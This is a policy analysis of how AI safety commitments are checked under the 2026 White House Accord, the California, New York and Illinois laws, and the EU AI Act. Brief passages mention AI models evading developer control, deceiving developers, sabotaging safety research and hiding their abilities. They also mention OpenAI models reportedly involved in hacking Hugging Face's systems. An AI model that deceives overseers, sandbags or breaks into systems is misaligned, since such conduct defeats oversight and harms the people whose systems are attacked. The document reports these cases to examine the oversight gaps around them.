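These dates make the Accord much easier to check. On 1 January an outsider can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and any company still exploring options will have missed the deadline. The December wording also refers only to an "auditor", without the alternative of an "evaluator", which may be a deliberate tightening or just shorthand.

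The board review is the only step that explicitly involves checking compliance with the Accord, but it has the softest wording. A company whose committee hasn't met by the end of January can say that it aimed to and fell short. The order of the steps is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they will assess, and the committees are supposed to meet by the day those standards are due. The first board reviews will probably have little to examine beyond a plan, a contract and perhaps some early test results.

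CNA's report does not name an auditor for any of the six companies. The deadline is still weeks away, so this isn't evidence of a breach. But the reported terms require each company only to hire an auditor, not to announce who it is. In January, someone following the Accord could ask each signatory for the auditor's name, the scope of the contract and whether any of the findings will be public. A company could refuse to answer without breaking the reported terms, but its refusal would show how much the public has to take on trust.

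The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI among the companies at the meeting, so the relevant board for Musk's AI business is presumably SpaceX's.

### The 2023 and 2026 pledges compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What do companies promise? | Eight kinds of practice, including red-teaming, security, watermarks, public reports and research on social risks | Controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, with three layers of checks on those controls |
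| Who checks? | Nobody | An internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| Against what standard? | None beyond the text | Whether controls operate "as intended", with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 |
| Who sees the result? | There is no result, though the public can read reports on individual models | The board committee, with no duty to publish |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing in the text | The team and the committee are to have problems fixed, with no outside penalty |

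The Accord is stronger on checking than the 2023 promises but covers less. It doesn't address watermarks, bias or privacy, and it covers the theft of model weights only so far as a company treats theft as part of "cybersecurity". It also has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to publish model reports, so in that respect an outsider may learn more from a company that keeps its 2023 promises than from one that keeps only the Accord.

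Five companies have signed both texts. Because the Accord is voluntary, it does not release them from the older text, which only regulations can replace. Google's 2023 promise to publish reports on significant new models, for example, still stands.

### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord contains no common standard. Business Standard notes that it does not specify a single testing method, and the companies' regular meetings are supposed to fill the gap. Until they do, two companies could both report successful audits even if one audit covered every model in training and the other covered only a few monitoring tools. The "minimum internal standards" due in January may not solve this, because "internal" suggests that each company will write its own.

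Auditors need no accreditation, licence or particular qualifications, and the word "independent" has no definition. The company chooses its auditor, which raises questions about money and influence that apply well beyond this pledge.

The lack of a duty to publish may matter most to outsiders. According to the text, the four layers together should give customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. But the reports go to the board committee, so under this wording a customer might never learn that an audit took place, let alone that it went badly. A company can choose to publish, and one with good results has a reason to. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had a bad result, worries about revealing security weaknesses, or just doesn't like publishing.

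Finally, there is no penalty for breaking the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When asked about bad actors, he said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could act. He did not mention the FTC, which enforces the federal law against deceiving consumers, even though its chairman helps lead the task force.

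The uncertainty worries some people who like the Accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, broadly welcomes the document but asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. It argues that without rules on sanctions, officials could punish one company harshly and ignore another.

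The Accord also doesn't apply to a company that didn't sign it. The Cato Institute raises the case of a new developer that reaches the frontier next year and ignores the Accord. Courts might treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care and judge the newcomer by them, but that would take a lawsuit and probably several years.

### The case for self-policing and the case against

Defenders can first argue that the pledge is faster than legislation. The deadline for hiring auditors falls about three months after the signing, and Congress was unlikely to produce anything that quickly. In mid-September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). On the day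 of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. By 1 October, a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

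Comparing the Accord with an ideal law is somewhat unfair, since the realistic alternative in September was no federal scheme. But the Trump administration can't take full credit for filling that gap, because the White House was part of the reason it existed. Reuters reported that Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

The Cato Institute's main argument is flexibility. Methods for testing models change quickly, so a law that prescribed today's tests could force companies to keep running them after better ones appeared. Letting companies choose their auditors also means they don't have to wait for a government office to license auditors. The need for flexibility is a good reason not to fix the tests in advance, but it hardly justifies leaving out a duty to name the auditor or publish a summary of the findings, because neither would tie anyone to a particular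 method.

The board committee may be the most useful part. Many AI developers already have internal safety teams, but a team can raise an alarm and get no response. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. If a similar warning reached a committee whose stated job was to see that problems were fixed, directors would find it harder to say later that they hadn't known. The Cato Institute argues that audit records could also help a court in a lawsuit tell recklessness from an honest blind spot. Both benefits depend on what the staff and the auditor write down, and on whether the committee is willing to overrule the chief executive.

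Critics think no arrangement of this kind will work as long as companies can profit from taking risks while others bear the harm. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the danger was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change to the race between developers. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

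Trump says outside policing is impractical. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He has a point, because few people outside the companies know how to examine a frontier model. But the Accord relies on outsiders to do this, so its signatories evidently think it is possible. The disagreement is about who sends the outsiders and who is told what they find.

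The last argument for the Accord is that it could lead to a law. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and companies that have already built the four layers would have less reason to fight a statute requiring them. Supporters of the 2023 pledges, including the Center for AI Safety in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, also hoped they would lead to something binding, but three years later Congress was still at an impasse. That record is a reason to doubt the argument, although the 2026 pledge is closer to a form that legislators could use.

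Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July with four other cosponsors. The bill would require internal risk management and independent assessment. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

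## Who must check under American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the largest AI developers, while bills like the Frontier Act are still pending in Congress. All three laws require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, rather than setting detailed safety rules themselves. A company that breaks its own rules therefore also breaks the law. Only Illinois also requires an outside auditor to check compliance, starting in January 2028.

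### How California makes a framework binding

California's Senate Bill 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides companies into two groups. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must write a framework, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue doesn't need one.

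The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

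A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, and the dangers of models the company uses only internally. The act lists the subjects but lets the company decide how to address them. A developer could choose a threshold that no model will reach for years and still comply.

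However, once a company puts a definite promise in its framework, breaking it is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. For example, if a large developer's Californian framework promised annual external audits, as G42's framework does, skipping one would break state law. But the duty applies only to the framework that the act requires, so it doesn't cover a separate voluntary policy such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

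A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Critics therefore get an explanation to examine, which they didn't clearly get when xAI dropped its hacking thresholds in 2025. But a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old text binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the act doesn't settle that point. It also doesn't define "material" or require the reasons to be good.

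SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements about risk also covers statements made outside the framework, so a company that lied in a blog post or a voluntary policy about a safeguard against biological weapons could violate the act without having broken any promise.

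Companies have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a company that failed to follow its own framework because of an honest misreading. A court might still consider the company's honesty when setting the penalty.

### What California learns, and from whom

No California official has a duty to check whether a company follows its framework. The state relies mostly on companies and their employees to report problems.

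Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Members of the public can't use the state's public records law to get these reports or summaries. They will get an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

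Employees may be a better source of information about broken promises. The act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them has reasonable cause to believe that the company skipped a test its framework requires, that employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

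Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. These protections don't cover talking to journalists. They also don't cover employees in other jobs, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them when they report violations.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on the violation's severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but doesn't face its fine. The clause provides only for fines and doesn't mention court orders to delay a release or restore a safeguard.

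### Describing third parties without hiring an auditor

SB 53 mentions third parties in two disclosure requirements, and a company can meet both by stating that it used none. The company's framework must describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

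California's SB 53 has no audit clause, although legislators had considered requiring audits. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the report. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 contained a weaker requirement, with annual audits starting in 2030. Legislators then amended the bill on 5 September 2025, adding the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents that are now law, according to a California Legislature analysis.

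Without a required auditor, the state depends on an insider to come forward or an outsider to spot a breach in public documents. There was a reasonable case for leaving out an audit requirement, because few firms knew how to audit a frontier developer in 2025, and requiring developers to hire one of them might have produced superficial reports. A start date of 2030 would have dealt with much of that problem.

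### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

About a month after SB 53 took effect, an outside group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February 2026 that the group said OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the act, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex the week before.

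The model was the first that OpenAI launched with a "High" cybersecurity rating under its Preparedness Framework. In the system card, OpenAI described the rating as a precaution. According to The Midas Project, a High rating also required OpenAI to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those protections.

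OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the framework requires the extra protections only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests until it had better ones.

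Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one was unable to do so. It added that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The attorney general sued OpenAI nine months later.

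The dispute is partly about what the framework meant on the day of the release, which a court could decide by reading it. The system card might help show what OpenAI had intended, but it might also show that the company was changing a rule it had just broken. The dispute is also about what the model could do and which protections were in place. An auditor with access to the test results could have helped with that, but SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to have one.

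The complaint also suggests a problem with making companies' own words binding: if a precise promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers have a reason to make it vaguer. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Companies must publish their reasons for changes, which gives some protection because outsiders can see when a company weakens its text, but this doesn't help if the text was vague from the start.

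### An incident that California's reporting rules missed

The Hugging Face hack in July fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack voluntarily and later asked the state to strengthen its AI law.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap in disclosure. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer therefore may not have to tell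 the state when its model breaks into another company's systems.

The duty to follow a framework has no such threshold of harm. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. He said the framework requires certain safeguards before development of such a model can continue, and Johnston read it the same way. If they are right and OpenAI lacked those safeguards, it may have broken SB 53 even though it had no incident to report. Whether they are right again depends on OpenAI's wording and on evidence in the company's possession.

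### New York's missing audit clause

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed SB 53 closely and dropped a stronger proposal of its own to do so.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit. The auditor would have examined each large developer's safety and security protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The developer would have published a redacted report and sent it to the state's homeland security division.

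But Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, which removed the audit requirement, on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the frameworks and transparency reports the law requires are now identical to California's.

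Unlike California, New York has a dedicated office to oversee its law, within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers will send their safety reports to this office instead of the attorney general. The office can also write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. A regulator that reads every report and can specify what goes in it may notice a breach sooner than a prosecutor waiting for a complaint. But the office probably could not bring back compulsory audits by rule, because the legislature has just removed them.

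The office and the attorney general will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Readers should confirm these figures in the statute, since AlgeriaTech is a secondary source.

### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay gives developers time to build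 compliance programmes.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, sets out how the audit works. The signed act may differ in detail, so a formal complaint should quote the signed text.

1. Every year from 2028, each large frontier developer hires a third party with experience of using experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
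2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks. The report describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses the company's internal controls, and lists the information the auditor reviewed.
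4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

The Illinois audit covers the company's duty to comply with its framework, so the auditor has to examine whether the company kept its own promises, which the White House Accord doesn't require. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements and the reports that accompany new models.

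The Illinois audit requirement still has limits. Like the Accord's auditor, the Illinois auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's own standard is any good. The phrase "substantially complied" leaves room for minor breaches, and perhaps for disputes over which breaches are minor. The Senate text requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

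The Senate text lets state officials request the auditor's report, but the company may redact it on grounds of trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must explain each redaction as far as it can and keep the full report. An official who suspects the company of hiding an embarrassing finding as a trade secret would probably need to use other legal powers to see the original.

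Illinois also requires faster incident reporting than California. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by Illinois Senate GOP (2026). But the Senate text defines an incident the same way California does, so the shorter deadline wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face hack.

### California's rules for auditors

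On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors of AI companies, but neither requires a company to hire an auditor.

California's Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations apply, what qualifies them and how they can lose the designation. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require AI developers or operators to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, also calls the scheme voluntary. Some descriptions of the bill are out of date, such as a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, which describes a standards commission that the final law doesn't create.

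Companies may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite a good audit as evidence that it took care, while an injured person could argue that the audit missed the danger.

Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit". The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. Auditors must meet independence rules and keep their evidence for at least ten years. If they break the rules, the agency can remove them from the register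 and refer them to the attorney general.

Under AB 1405, an auditor must state in its report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, if these are within the audit's scope, and disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. Knowing about those gaps would help readers judge how reliable the auditor's conclusion is. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

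California regulates auditors but doesn't require companies to be audited. Illinois does require audits, but it doesn't license auditors, and its first audits are due a year before California's register has to open. Even after the register opens, an auditor working only on Illinois compliance may not need to register, because "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California law.

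| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish? | Large frontier developers publish frameworks, and all frontier developers publish reports on new models | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | The state publishes criteria and a register of auditors |
| Who must audit? | Nobody | Nobody | A third party hired by each large developer, annually from 2028 | Nobody |
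| Who receives the report? | No audit report. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries | No audit report. The new office receives safety reports | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The company that ordered the audit |
| Who enforces? | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency, with referral to the attorney general under AB 1405 |
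| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Reportedly $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of designation or registration, with no fine for developers |

### Whether the penalties are large enough

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, California's threshold for a large developer. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, which is $1 million every minute and a half.

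A company tempted to break a promise would also consider its chance of getting caught. Suppose that a developer can release a model a week early by skipping a test, that the model adds 1% to its revenue, and that the attorney general has a one in five chance of winning the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty is $200,000. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the extra week is worth about $96,000, so it would expect to lose money by skipping the test. The same week is worth about $9.6 million to a company with $50 billion in revenue, which is nearly ten times the maximum penalty. On these assumptions, the fine stops deterring companies once their annual revenue passes roughly $1 billion, although SB 53 mainly targets companies larger than that.

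These numbers are only illustrative and could change considerably depending on how courts count violations. If a company left a required document unpublished for 30 days and a court treated each day as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $30 million, though SB 53 doesn't define a violation this way. Beyond any penalty, a lawsuit could expose internal records, worry customers and distract senior staff for years. The attorney general can also bring claims under other laws, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

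Illinois penalises companies that fail to have an audit, but with the same limits. A large developer could refuse an audit and risk $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, even the higher amount is 0.006% of revenue. Such a company would probably care more about the embarrassment of openly refusing a compulsory audit than about the fine.

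### Federal efforts to override state laws

Federal law could displace all of these duties, which lawyers call pre-emption. President Trump has tried to move in that direction with his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order directs federal agencies to identify state AI laws that obstruct innovation or conflict with federal policy and to challenge them, including in court.

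The order doesn't cancel any state law, because a president can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senators' talks on a federal safety bill, which could have included another attempt to block state regulation, had stalled by the end of September 2026. The voluntary White House Accord doesn't override the state laws either.

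States have kept passing laws despite the order. New York completed the RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois and California passed their audit laws later in 2026. Anyone preparing a complaint should still check for a new federal statute or court ruling, because SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

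The states have also left room for federal rules to replace some of their own. California can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. The Illinois Senate text would let a federal standard replace the whole act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a federal law didn't require such audits, Illinois developers would still need an auditor unless Congress or a court set the state requirement aside.

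## Who must check under European Union law

The AI Office, a European Union regulator, can read a frontier developer's unpublished safety documents, question the company about them and test the model itself. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, a 2024 law that places duties on "providers", the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office.

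### From the act to a company's framework

The act's duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on its model of its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. These providers must also evaluate and red-team their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from hackers. Models released before August 2025 have a transition period, so anyone preparing a complaint should check the release date first.

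The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But the duties themselves are brief. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company's framework comes under review in five steps:

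1. The act requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks.
2. The provider decides whether to show compliance through the Code or in some other way.
3. If it signs the safety and security chapter, it undertakes to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date.
4. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
5. The AI Office can then compare the framework with the Code, and the company's conduct with the framework.

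The chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies less freedom than California's law does. For the main dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a company's framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not reached. The company must justify its choice, and may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

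At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". The Code doesn't require the signatory to send this assessment to the AI Office, but the office can ask for it, and an investigator would probably want to see it first.

### Who has signed, and what a refusal changes

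OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Signatories may change, so it's worth checking the current version of the European Commission's (2025) list.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. xAI therefore needs another method for its transparency and copyright duties, and Meta needs one for all its duties. Meta's refusal still makes the company harder to check, because it has not promised to bring in outside evaluators or to send the AI Office a framework by a fixed deadline. The Commission would have to argue that the act's general wording requires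 these steps.

CSET says that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the act. But the Code itself states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so regulators could still find that a signatory has broken the act.

### The duty to bring in outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, signatories must have independent external evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Independent evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and it does not control their conclusions. They must have expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models. The company must give them adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

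There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and no other known difference materially increases the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship that outperforms all earlier models should not.

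The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication also qualifies if the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that nobody assessed under the Code. This matters less for new frontier models, which usually outperform those of July 2025.

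The second exception applies if the company searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it must explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office. The explanation should show whether the company offered terms that a good evaluator would accept.

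After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

All this outside work consists of testing the model. The Code doesn't require an outsider to check whether the company followed its framework, which Illinois will require from 2028. It requires outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and other external assurance only "as appropriate". That leaves the company, through its yearly assessment, and the AI Office to check compliance.

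### What companies must report

Signatories must send the AI Office these documents:

| Document | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of approval, which must come at least two weeks before release | Risk levels, planned safeguards and who is responsible for them |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report | Why the risks are acceptable, test results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and available reports by outside evaluators |
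| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | New results, and what changed and why |
| First incident report | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | What happened, the harm, the model's role and the company's response |

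The incident deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Cyberattacks are in the five-day category, with no minimum for casualties or dollar damage. The Hugging Face hack, which fell outside California's definition, therefore seems to fit this category, although lawyers disagree about how far the act covers models in testing.

The public sees much less, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. An outsider often won't know whether a company sent a report on time or whether the AI Office objected to it.

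### The Commission's powers and the maximum fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office first asks for documents and information, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

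The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, while California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of revenue. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

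For the larger company, even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would cost €15 million on average, more than it would gain by skipping a test in the earlier Californian example. But 3% is a ceiling, and the actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also show that the breach was intentional or negligent.

The AI Office has separate powers over AI systems, the products built on models. Amendments to the act in 2026 put it in charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, for these systems, the office can inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties. A framework about model risk falls mainly under the model rules, so a complaint should specify whether it concerns the model or the product.

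The public complaint form doesn't cover the duties that apply to general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build on a model can complain through a separate channel, and people with a professional connection to the provider, including contractors, can report anonymously. A researcher who spots a broken promise would do better to find an affected business or an insider than to use the form.

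### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

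Borak quotes a spokesman as saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and a second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Some providers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), so the lack of a request doesn't mean that the Commission had cleared a company.

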